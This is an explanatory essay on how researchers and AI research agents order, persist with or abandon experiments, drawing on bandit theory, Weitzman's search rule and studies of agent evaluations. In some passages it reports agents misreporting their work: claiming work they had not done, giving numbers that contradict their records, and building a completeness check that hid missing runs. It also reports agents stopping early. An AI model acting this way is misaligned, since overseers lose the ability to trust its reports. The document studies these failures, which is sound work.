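Suppose each experiment has a 0.144 chance of finding an improvement. She runs $m$ experiments at once, keeps at most one improvement from each round and builds on it in the next. Over $R$ rounds she can expect

$$R\left(1 - 0.856^m\right)$$

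improvements.

| Machines | Rounds | Experiments | Expected improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 17.3 |

If a researcher has six machines and time for ten rounds of experiments, doubling the machines adds 2.4 improvements and doubling the time adds 6.1. She can keep only one improvement per round, so ten rounds give her at most ten improvements, however many machines she has. The gap between the two gains shrinks if she can combine several improvements from the same round.

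Parallel work requires far fewer tests when a researcher can write down all her questions in advance. She could number ten possible explanations from 0 to 9 in binary, which takes four digits, and run four tests at once, using each to check whether a different digit of the right explanation's number is 1. She would get the answer in one round of four tests, instead of an average of 3.4 tests spread over three or four rounds.

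The theory of *bandit problems* supports the same conclusion. In these problems, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and tries to keep her *regret* low, meaning the payoff she loses by not always choosing the best option. In the batched version, as *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) defines it, she commits to a list of choices and sees their payoffs only at the end of the batch. According to *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019), the number of batches she needs for the best possible worst-case regret grows only like $\log\log T$, where $T$ is the total number of choices. For a million choices this is about 4 with base-2 logarithms, ignoring constant factors. *Batched bandit problems* (2015), which grew out of clinical trials, gives a policy whose regret falls doubly exponentially as batches are added.

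Those results assume a fixed list of options. Tuning a program's settings nearly fits this assumption, so parallel experiments should work well for it. When each result suggests an idea nobody had listed, the number of rounds matters much more.

SkyPilot, whose software launches computing jobs, ran Karpathy's Autoresearch with parallel experiments. It gave a coding agent 16 graphics processors, and in eight hours the agent submitted about 910 five-minute training runs, many in waves of 10 to 13. The program's validation error fell from 1.003 to 0.974. SkyPilot reports that a simulated agent running one experiment at a time took nine times as long, 72 hours, to reach the same error. But the parallel agent ran nine times as many experiments per hour, which accounts for the whole difference. The simulation therefore seems to assume that a serial agent would have needed just as many experiments,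 although it could have learned from each one before choosing the next.

SkyPilot also credits parallelism with a discovery about network width. The agent tried six widths in one wave, saw the trend and picked the best, whereas a serial agent might have tried one slightly wider network, seen no gain and moved on. The advantage comes partly from planning experiments as a group, which a serial agent could also do by testing the same six widths in a row, though not if it searched greedily.

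With a fixed budget, running more experiments in parallel often leaves fewer chances to learn from results. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve language models, offers a sequential search that tests one candidate per round and a beam search that keeps up to four programs and tries two changes to each. The beam search uses results only after all eight experiments in a round finish, so a budget of 80 experiments gives it ten rounds, compared with 80 for the sequential search.

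### What to blame for a failed experiment

In the camera example, a failed test always ruled something out. In practice, an experiment can fail because the idea is bad, the code is faulty, or the test is too weak to detect a real gain.

Suppose the researcher gives an idea a probability of 0.30 of being good. She codes it correctly with probability 0.8. Her test has 50% *power*, meaning that it detects a real gain half the time when the code is correct. It also has a 5% false-positive rate, so a bad idea appears to work 5% of the time. For simplicity, assume that a bug always hides the gain. (If buggy experiments also passed 5% of the time, the answers would change by less than 0.01.)

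The test shows no gain. A good idea gives this result with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, and a bad one with probability 0.95. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the idea is good falls to

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.6}{0.30 \times 0.6 + 0.70 \times 0.95} = 0.21$$

With 95% power, a good idea fails with probability only $1 - 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.24$, and the same calculation gives a 0.10 chance that a failed idea is good. If other untested ideas have a 0.20 chance of being good, an idea that failed the weak test is still as promising as a new one, so the result hardly helps the researcher decide what to do next. An idea that failed the strong test is only half as likely to be good as a new one, so she has reason to move on.

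The calculation also shows where to look for the fault:

| Explanation of the failure | Test with 50% power | Test with 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| The idea is bad | 79% | 90% |
| The idea is good but the code is faulty | 7% | 8% |
| The idea and code are good but the test missed the gain | 14% | 2% |

If she still wants to save the idea after the weak test, she should run a stronger test, and if she still wants to save it after that, she should check the code. Because the code she tested might be faulty, even a test with perfect power could not lower the probability that the idea works below 0.08. If she were certain that the code was correct, the test with 95% power would lower it to 0.02.

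Mistakes in coding and test design also affect which hypotheses she tries next. Suppose there is an even chance that unusual angles cause many of the bird program's errors. If they do, each idea about angles has a 40% chance of working, and if they don't, none will work. Each idea therefore starts with a 20% chance of working. If her test results are always correct, the next idea's chance falls to 15% after rotated photographs fail, to 11% after mirrored ones fail, and to 7% after tilted ones fail.

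Now suppose her best idea about something else has a 0.12 chance of working. If her tests never erred, she should stop testing ideas about angles after two failures. With her usual coding errors and a test with 50% power, she should stop only after six. Someone reading her list of hypotheses would see four more poor ideas and might conclude that she chooses them badly, even though she reasoned correctly from her results. The serial pipeline model can't represent this because it assumes that her coding doesn't affect her hypothesis score.

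#### Faulty code and lucky code

AI agents sometimes blame ideas for faults in their code. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI agents, describes one whose code ran out of memory and which concluded that the method "doesn't scale". It investigated further and found that the code was building a large matrix it didn't need. Once it replaced the matrix, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

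Good results can mislead in the same way, because part of the gain may come from the particular program rather than the idea. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote down ideas for improving programs that classify data in tables and had AI agents implement each idea many times from scratch. They collected 3,048 attempts across three sets of experiments. Among programs that a language model judged faithful to a given idea, the standard deviation in accuracy was typically about one percentage point.

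They then picked the idea and program that looked best in development and tested them on other data. Under one way of running the agents, the chosen program beat the baseline by 0.48 points, while fresh implementations of the same idea beat it by 0.10. Under another, the gains were 0.80 and 0.35. A few tasks produced most of this difference, and on the median task it was about 0.03 points. But gains in ML research are often small too, and a researcher who credits the idea with all 0.48 points may spend several cycles building on an idea that adds little.

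Hardware differences can distort results in the same way. SkyPilot's agent noticed that identical programs had an error about 0.005 lower on the faster of its two types of processor, which completed more training steps in the five minutes allowed. That difference was larger than the agent's improvement in any phase after the first. From then on, the agent screened ideas on the slower processors and confirmed the best on the faster ones.

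#### Ways to find the fault

The usual way to tell what caused a result is to change one thing at a time, and *The Agentic Researcher* makes this a rule. Safdar and Saadeldin had their agent run one experiment at a time, accepting slower progress to get a clear result on each hypothesis.

A researcher can change several things at once and still tell their effects apart if the experiments are planned together. A grid of three values of one setting and four of another takes 12 runs and shows the effect of each setting and any interaction between them. In the sequential search in *Auto-Research Arena*, the agent may combine several edits in one proposal, but the system also prompts it for follow-up experiments that separate their effects.

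*Unsatz* (2026) offers a more direct way to find out why an agent failed. Agents in this benchmark buy experiments on an artificial world and submit a program that describes how it works. For 197 failed attempts, the researchers combined the failing agent's experiments with the model structure that a successful GPT agent had found for the same world. This combination passed the hidden tests in 180 cases. The reverse combination, the failing agent's structure with the GPT agent's experiments, passed in only 11. In most of these attempts, therefore, the agent had run adequate experiments but drawn the wrong hypothesis from them. The method needs someone to have solved the problem already, so it suits a benchmark better than a new research project.

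A simpler remedy is to record weak tests as weak. *VERITAS* (2026), a system that tests hypotheses on medical images, can label evidence "underpowered" instead of choosing between support and refutation. With a frontier model, it gave the right final verdict 98% of the time on hypotheses designed to have too little data, though there were only six of these.

A check can also contain the error it is meant to catch. In one project in *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its launch schedule. It then built its completeness check from the same schedule, so the check reported that every run had finished even though those four were missing.

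### How well AI agents use their results

All of this assumes that results influence the next decision. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *feedback blindness* for a language model's tendency to repeat its earlier plan without taking new results into account. The problem seemed severe in 2025. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had language models choose 128 genes to switch off in each of five rounds, looking for genes with a particular effect on the cell. In some runs they shuffled the results to make the feedback useless. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 such genes with real feedback and 57.6 with shuffled feedback. On another, it found 51.8 with real feedback and 57.6 with shuffled feedback. Its choices evidently came from its prior knowledge of genes.

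Newer models do respond to earlier results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports that hiding the results of earlier rounds lowered performance for every language model it tested on a similar task. A model trained specifically to adapt to feedback still did better. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra choose among four ways of collecting data, using a record of how each had scored before. Its choices changed when they swapped the scores between options, but not when they moved each option and its score together to a different place in the record, so the choices depended on the scores rather than their position. In a longer planning task, the altered scores led the agent to explore the wrong options and lowered its final result, even though it was also collecting new measurements.

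Responding to feedback does not always help much. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) compared a system that repeatedly consulted a language model, giving it detailed feedback, to one that used a single recommendation. It found no detectable advantage for repeated feedback across 36 biological assays. The setting allowed few measurements, and a small advantage remains possible.

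Agents also keep their conclusions after noticing results that contradict them. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave agents biological data, then edited the data so that it no longer supported the original answer. The Claude agents noticed the loss of evidence but still earned 77% of the credit for the original answer. Harmless edits, such as renaming genes, left 98% of answers unchanged, so the test measured how the agents used evidence.

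*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the records and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. These figures are for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model from OpenAI, and newer systems have overtaken all three. The 26% is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise.

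In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), language models could compare a result with a prediction, but often failed to work out the prediction or to run the decisive test in time. When the researchers told seven models what each hypothesis predicted, the models scored between 0.88 and 1.00 at judging the results. When the models had to derive the predictions themselves, they scored between 0.51 and 0.74, and in live sessions between 0.09 and 0.58. In one session of 24 experiments, the agent committed to a diagnosis before running the test that refuted it, which gave a reading of 0.60 where the diagnosis predicted 0.79.

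A good first hypothesis doesn't guarantee a good second one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which experts found the agents' initial hypotheses cogent and interesting. When experiments falsified those hypotheses, the agents struggled to come up with new approaches.

### Refining or changing direction

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. After analysing its results, the system decides whether to return to an earlier stage, and which one. It *proceeds* if the evidence supports the hypothesis, and *refines* the experiment if the results are weak but the direction seems sound. If the approach is fundamentally flawed, it *pivots* by returning to hypothesis generation, with the failure recorded as new evidence.

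To find out what each part of the system contributes, the study removed parts and ran the system on ten ML topics, keeping the best of three attempts on each. A language model scored the papers from 1 to 10.

| Version | Topics with a finished paper | Mean score of finished papers |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 5.62 |
| Without debate among agents | 10 of 10 | 4.25 |
| Without lessons from earlier runs | 9 of 10 | 5.14 |
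| Without "self-healing" | 6 of 10 | 4.83 |

"Self-healing" covers both the repair of broken code and the choice to refine or pivot. Without it, the first unrecoverable error ended the run, which is probably why four topics produced no paper. The drop from 5.62 to 4.83 also understates the effect of removing it, because the topics that still produced papers were mostly easier ones. The experiment is good evidence that a system should go back and fix its code, but it provides little evidence about the value of pivoting, because Liu, Qiu and colleagues never removed that choice on its own.

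One of the paper's own cases shows the system making the wrong choice after a result. The system had to compare eight ways of estimating a model's accuracy from little data, and all eight gave a result of zero. An automatic check flagged this, but the system carried on and wrote a paper that scored 4. The reported numbers were real measurements, so the system's safeguards against invented results did not catch the problem. In a second run, scripted human guidance told the system to check that the methods gave different results, and the paper scored 8.

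*Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) comes closer to measuring the value of learning itself. Its system can run small pilot experiments to inform a full-scale decision, and it keeps a library of lessons from past work. On ARC-Bench, the benchmark that Liu, Qiu and colleagues created, the system scored 0.674. It scored 0.565 without the pilots and 0.506 without the library. With the full records of past experiments instead of the lessons drawn from them, it scored nearly as high, at 0.649.

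### A robot project with and without a source of direction

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, studied the same question over a longer project. Their agents looked for better ways to train a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles. An earlier version of the system had drifted into making small refinements to its current best method.

To prevent this, the new system records each experiment on a card. Before training starts, the agents write down what they expect and what result would count against the hypothesis, and they can't change this later. One experiment improved the score by 2.6 points but was recorded as a failure because its card set the threshold at 3. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) similarly requires an agent to state how strongly it believes a hypothesis and to tie every change in that belief to a piece of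 evidence. Without this rule, one agent in the study went straight from evidence to new hypotheses or tests and never stated an updated belief.

The most successful line of work in the robot project came from working out why two earlier experiments had failed. The robot's program, the student, learned by imitating an expert program. The first experiment was meant to make the student respond more consistently, but analysis showed that its steering had become half as sensitive to obstacles. The second gave the student more capacity and a stronger incentive to avoid obstacles, and this failed too. The agents then examined the expert and found that it had never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments, so the student had no examples of sidestepping to learn from. They generated new demonstrations in which the expert sidesteps and brakes and trained the same student on them, and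 the score rose from a starting point of 78.72 to 90.96 out of 100.

Zhang and colleagues ran the whole project twice. In one run, the agents could consult *kkanbu*, a program that answers questions using one researcher's stored preferences about what is worth studying. In the other, they had only the project's general instructions. The agents without kkanbu made the discovery about the sidestepping expert and produced the best trained robot. The best robot from the run with kkanbu scored 88.48. Results contradicted the hypothesis in 20 of the 27 completed experiments with kkanbu and 19 of the 27 without it.

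Agents with and without kkanbu differed mainly in where they looked and what they remembered. Only those with kkanbu tried to adjust the robot's behaviour after training. One adjustment, a filter that stops the robot from steering into obstacles, raised a trained robot's score from 87.54 to 92.43, the highest in the project. However, the agents chose the filter's setting using the same tests that produced the score. Without kkanbu, the 11 parallel lines of research could not see each other's failures. Seven separately worked out that the expert was the problem before one acted on it, and three tried the same braking reward, in four experiments in total. With kkanbu, a failure in one line influenced the design of another within a day.

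These differences may not all come from kkanbu, because a different researcher ran each version, and the version with kkanbu ran 45 experiments while the other ran 34. The study also can't show that the cards prevented drift, because both versions used them. The only comparison with a system that had no cards is with the earlier system.

### Choosing the next experiment in a biology laboratory

The robot agents could run dozens of experiments, but a biology laboratory may wait weeks for each one, so choosing each experiment well matters more. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. The agent sees the evidence available at some point in a project and has to commit to a next step. The researchers score its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

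The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 40.8% and 40.5% of the criteria. These totals include criteria about understanding the evidence, on which agents did better. On average, the five agents tested met 47% of the criteria about what something was and 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

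For five central decisions that every agent had got wrong, Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint to the task, pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. With the hints, it got all five right. In one task, a compound that kills cells also set off a strong early signal, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment to test this but ranked it second. The hint was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, and GPT-6 Astra's score on that task rose from 20% to 75%.

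This suggests that the agents had the knowledge but failed to apply it when choosing an experiment. But GPT-6 Astra attempted each task only once without the hint and once with it, so some of the five might have changed on a second attempt even without the hint. The hints also came from people who knew the answers, and knowing which evidence to point to is a large part of choosing an experiment. The criteria follow what each laboratory decided, which may not always have been the best choice.

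## When to abandon a direction

Some LabBench agents made the mistake of ranking the right experiment second. In the serial pipeline model, this doesn't change the chance of success, because a product of probabilities is the same in any order. But order matters to the researcher, since the sooner she finds out that a project will fail, the less time she loses on it.

### Starting with the step most likely to fail

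Suppose the bird researcher has a project with two steps, and both must succeed. Step A, preparing a new set of photographs, takes one week and fails 10% of the time. Step B, getting an unusual network to train, takes two weeks and fails 60% of the time. She can do them in either order, and she drops the project as soon as one fails.

If she starts with A, she always spends one week and goes on to B in 90% of cases, so the project takes $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$ weeks on average. If she starts with B, it takes $2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 2.4$ weeks. Her chance of success is $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ either way.

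If she replaced each finished or dropped project with a similar one, she would average 6.7 successes a year starting with A and 7.8 starting with B. She would average 6.2 if she always completed both steps before looking at either result.

Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends doing first whatever gives the most information per unit of time, and offers two ways to measure this. The first counts the time an early failure would save, and assumes that a failure shows only at the end of a step. If step $i$ fails with probability $f_i$ and takes time $t_i$, comparing the two possible orders shows that A should come before B when

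$$\frac{f_A}{t_A} > \frac{f_B}{t_B}$$

A has a failure probability of 0.1 per week and B has 0.3, so B goes first. In a project with many steps that fail independently, it is enough to sort the steps by failure probability per week, highest first, although Steinhardt thought this would require comparing every possible order. Sorting works because swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't change the expected time spent on any other step.

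The second measure assumes that a failure can come to light at any moment during a step, at a constant rate. A step with success probability $p$ then has the failure rate

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{t}$$

which is 0.11 per week for A and 0.46 for B. The two measures can disagree. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If failures show only at the end, the easy task should go first, because its failure would save $0.1 \times 240 = 24$ minutes on average, compared with $0.6 \times 30 = 18$ the other way round. If failures can show at any moment, the hard task has a slightly higher rate (0.23 per hour against 0.21) and should go first.

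Steinhardt advises researchers to run a quick test of whether each step is likely to work before carrying out any of them in full, which is often better than just choosing an order for the steps. A researcher might download a few thousand examples before building a whole dataset, or replace a difficult component with one that is given the correct answers to see how well the complete system could perform at best.

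These quick tests help only if they seldom reject good projects. Suppose a two-day pilot catches half of the cases in which step B would fail. If it never rejects a case in which B would succeed, the average project takes 2.2 weeks instead of 2.4, and she needs 6.1 weeks per success instead of 6.7. If it wrongly rejects 30% of the cases in which B would succeed, the average project takes only 1.8 weeks, but she needs 7.3 weeks per success. If it rejects more than one in six of them, she needs more time per success than she would without the pilot.

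Steinhardt's evidence for the method is his own experience. He made little progress for over a year before adopting it and then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes contributed. The arithmetic depends instead on guesses about how likely each step is to fail, which he admits are rough.

### Choosing among alternatives

The ordering rule applies when every step has to work, but a researcher with several rival ideas needs only one of them to succeed. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves an idealised version of this second problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each holding an unknown reward, and pays a fee for each box she opens. She opens as many as she likes, one at a time, and keeps only the best reward she has found.

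Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price*, the sure reward that would make her indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. If opening takes no time, the reservation price $z$ of a box with fee $c$ and random reward $x$ satisfies

$$c = E[\max(x - z,\ 0)]$$

The searcher should next open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop when the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. If a box pays $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, its reservation price is $z = R - c/p$, where $c$ is the cost of opening it.

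Suppose the bird researcher is considering a bold idea and a safe one, and will use only one of them in the final program.

| | Bold idea | Safe idea |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 50% |
| Value if it succeeds | 10 | 6 |
| Expected net value if tested alone | 1 | 2 |
| Reservation price | 5 | 4 |

The safe idea is worth twice as much on its own, but she should test the bold one first. If it succeeds she stops, and if it fails she can still test the safe one, so the expected net value is

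$$-1 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-1 + 0.5 \times 6) = 2.6$$

If she starts with the safe idea and it succeeds, she has a reward of 6, which exceeds the bold idea's reservation price of 5, so she stops. If it fails, she tests the bold idea. The expected net value is

$$-1 + 0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-1 + 0.2 \times 10) = 2.5$$

In Weitzman's example, a company can develop one or both of two technologies to cut its costs. Alpha costs less to develop than omega, takes half as long, and has a higher and less variable expected payoff. Developing only alpha is worth 55.5, and developing only omega is worth 19.7. But omega has a 20% chance of saving 240, while alpha saves at most 100, so starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

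In this kind of search, the searcher can discard a bad outcome and open another box, losing only the fee. How far an outcome falls below the reservation price therefore doesn't affect the order in which to open the boxes. If the bold idea were worth 4 instead of 0 when it failed, its reservation price would still be 5. A wider spread of good outcomes raises the reservation price, much as a wider spread of candidates raises the expected quality of the best one.

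When all the rewards are equal, a researcher following Weitzman's rule starts with the option that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost. This is the opposite of the advice for steps that must all succeed. So before deciding what to try first, she needs to know whether her options are parts of one plan or rival plans.

The advantage of starting with the bold idea is small in both examples, and it can reverse. If she has time to test only one idea, she should choose the safe one. Weitzman points out that his rule doesn't give the right order when the searcher can open only some of the boxes, and that a deadline has a similar effect. He also assumes that opening one box gives no information about the others and that the searcher can't stop partway through opening one. He expected something like the rule to remain useful in real research and development, but conceded that this might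 be wishful thinking.

### How long to persist

Abandoning a direction partway through is usually the hardest decision in a project, because a direction rarely fails outright and instead just keeps producing nothing. The researcher can stop too early and drop an idea that would have worked, or stop too late and lose time she could have used on a better one.

Suppose 40% of the directions open to a researcher are workable. Starting a direction takes a week of reading and coding. After that, a workable direction has a 30% chance of producing a result each week, and an unworkable one never produces any. If a direction has produced nothing after a fixed number of weeks, she drops it and starts another.

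| Weeks before she gives up | Directions that produce a result | Workable directions she drops, as a share of all directions | Average weeks per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 28% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 26% | 14% | 14.0 |
| 6 | 35% | 5% | 16.4 |
| 12 | 39% | Under 1% | 24.1 |

Three weeks is the best time limit for a direction that hasn't worked yet. A researcher who follows it will still drop about a third of the workable directions, so dropping an idea that later succeeds for someone else isn't proof of bad judgement. AdaptiveSearch, an agent that switches from greedy to broader search when its score stops rising, uses this kind of limit.

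The example assumes that she knows how quickly a workable direction pays off. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) analyses what happens when she doesn't. In its model, a solver can spend resources at any time to think of a new approach, which is either valid or flawed. The problem is either easy or hard, and even a valid approach takes longer to succeed on a hard one. A run of failures can therefore mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard.

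For example, suppose that each approach is valid with probability 0.5 and that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds with probability 0.5 each week on an easy problem and 0.1 on a hard one. After four weeks without success, the probability that the first approach is valid falls from 50% to 26%, which gives the solver good reason to try a second. If the second also fails for four weeks, the probability that the first approach is valid rises to 30%, because the new failures make it more likely that the problem is hard, and four weeks without success on a hard problem are only weak evidence against an approach.

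Wu proves that the best policy in this model alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. The solver should also put increasing effort into the existing approaches before trying each new one. A solver who knew how hard the problem was would never return to an abandoned approach. The result is theoretical and assumes that approaches are valid or flawed independently. When ideas share a cause, as with the bird researcher's ideas about unusual angles, one failure is evidence against the others. The researcher then has to judge whether several failures point to a flaw her ideas share or to a problem that needs more patience.

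### Two unpublished papers and six days

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested whether AI agents can make such judgements. In what the researchers call a *shadow evaluation*, they gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer on the web, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

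They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One is about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other is about how to detect, without seeing the correct answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate in use.

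Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a 24-hour extension. It had $3,000 of credit for language model calls, as well as GPUs for experiments, a computer and web access. It could check its remaining time and money at any time, and create subagents to do parts of the work.

The agents managed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about likely problems expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

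The papers were still poor. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1, both clear rejections, and the graders rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions and the writing, but found the literature reviews impressive and a few minor results interesting.

#### Ideas dropped early

The agent on the personality project set aside 42 hours for open-ended exploration and planned to compare three methods. It tested the first, saw some basic positive results, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The researchers had required it to explore for 48 hours before writing, but a subagent could waive this rule if it judged the exploration sufficient.

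The agent on the detector project considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, enough for about 40 more attempts at the same pace, or for a few much stronger ones. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap".

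Both agents began with their most ambitious idea and tested it on small samples or on hand-picked or artificial data. A null result from such a weak test is little evidence against an idea, for the reasons given in "How a result changes the next hypothesis". Starting with the ambitious idea was reasonable, since Weitzman's rule often puts such ideas first. But Weitzman assumes that opening a box reveals what is in it. The agents' tests revealed much less, so they discarded their best ideas first and, according to the study, ended up with their weakest.

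Nguyen wrote in his review of the detector project that, in his experience, the internal signals the agent tried do not work. The agent may have been right to drop all six approaches, though for poor reasons. Its clearer mistakes were to generalise from those six and to stop looking for others.

#### Projects never dropped

At the level of the whole project, the agents made the opposite mistake. Each could ask a subagent that had not seen how the paper was written to review the finished version, and could also use outside AI reviewing tools. In about 15 rounds across the two projects, the subagents never recommended acceptance. They identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but listed them beside minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended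 accepting early drafts.

Neither agent started again with a different approach, although each could have given the question to a new subagent that knew nothing of the earlier attempts. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after another negative review. The researchers suspect that the agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

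The agents sometimes changed direction. The personality agent dropped its main claim when a test of a rival method contradicted it, and it spent nine hours of the extension on a new method that also failed. But these changes came late or stayed within the same line of work. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting with each one it discarded.

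#### How much two projects can show

The evidence is five runs, and the original authors graded only two. Two others were pilots without extended reasoning, and the fifth was a rerun with another model. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have undervalued a different approach.

The task also required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had found nothing, which may explain why the detector agent wrote up a negative result. A bug restarted the session 14 times in the detector run and five times in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. The researchers doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the two papers failed in similar ways even though one run had far more of them.

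It is also unclear how far the agents should have trusted their reviews. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. An agent that started again after every rejection would never finish if its reviewer rejected everything.

Interpreting the logs is also difficult. The researchers say some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they read the logs. Their collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or became locked into an early belief. The team published the reviews and most of the records so that others could check.

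### Runs with other models

To test whether the software was at fault, the researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own coding tool. It made different mistakes with its budget. It spent most of the $3,000 moving from one hypothesis to another before it began a larger test of one candidate, and it ran out of money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The resulting paper again made no new contribution, and the AI reviewer rejected it, though this agent did find and use real data in which the conditions had changed.

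One agent stopped exploring too early, and another explored for so long that it could no longer test anything properly. Telling them to explore longer would have helped the first but harmed the second.

*Into the Unknown*, a larger test published two months later, also covers newer models. It tested nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on writing follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in directions that the papers' own authors proposed. The authors also set conditions that a good follow-up must meet, and none of the 135 follow-ups met all of them.

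Most of these failures had nothing to do with abandonment. In 114 of the papers, the agents broke a rule of honest reporting, most often by claiming work they had not done or giving numbers that contradicted their own records. But the study also provides evidence that agents stopped early. They had no time limit but spent only about 14 hours per paper on average. In early trials they often ended a session with an incomplete paper, so the researchers began restarting them, up to five times, and asking them to check whether they had finished. According to the logs, agents also reduced the scope of their own projects and failed to go back when they should have. Early stopping also occurred in PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train language models. According to a note on its public results, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out.

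*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports how agents responded to criticism when they chose their own question. A critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run, and the agents adopted most of them. In every run the criticism changed how the agents measured or compared something, but never their choice of question. The agents may have chosen well in the first place, so this doesn't prove that they were too stubborn. But it resembles the behaviour in the shadow evaluations, where feedback improved the details and did not change the direction.

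Recent models still get weak results on open-ended projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars of computing. The test covered only one technique, and the score doesn't show whether the agents lacked ideas or abandoned the right one.

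The shadow-evaluation team calls its findings tentative in its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. It plans to repeat the evaluations regularly with more papers, newer models and better software around the models.

### Judgement as one more stage

A defender of the serial pipeline model can accept all of this and add judgement as a stage. On this view, the agents scored close to 1 on engineering and close to 0 on judgement, so the product of the two scores was close to 0 and the projects failed, as the model predicts.

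This reply has merit. Before the runs, seven of the 12 collaborators named creativity and judgement as the most likely cause of failure, and they were roughly right. The reply also explains why better engineering alone would not have rescued the papers. The essay makes the same point about speed by citing *Amdahl's law*, which says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can become. If judgement takes half of a project's time, making everything else 100 times faster only about halves the total. Separate stage scores are still useful to a researcher planning her work, because Steinhardt's rule requires an estimate of how likely each step is to fail.

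It is hard to choose a score for the new stage. In the example of the researcher who drops directions after a fixed time, the natural score is the share of directions that produce a result. This is 12% for someone who gives up after one week and 35% for someone who waits six, so the second scores nearly three times as high. Yet they need almost the same time per result, 16.7 weeks and 16.4. Someone who waits 12 weeks scores highest, at 39%, but takes by far the longest per result. Training an agent to raise this score would therefore teach it to persist too long.

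Replacing the score with average weeks per result would rank these researchers correctly, but it would hide that one of the first two needs more patience and the other less. A developer can't tell from a single judgement score whether an agent needs more patience or less, and one agent in the shadow evaluations needed both corrections.

The best limit also depends on the researcher's other skills. If she codes more slowly, so that a workable direction produces a result with probability 0.1 each week instead of 0.3, she should wait five weeks before giving up instead of three. Adjusting the limit saves only about two weeks per result (34 instead of 36), but an examiner still can't judge whether she quits at the right time without knowing how well she codes. Similarly, dropping a project after a failed pilot for step B is good judgement only if the pilot seldom rejects sound projects.

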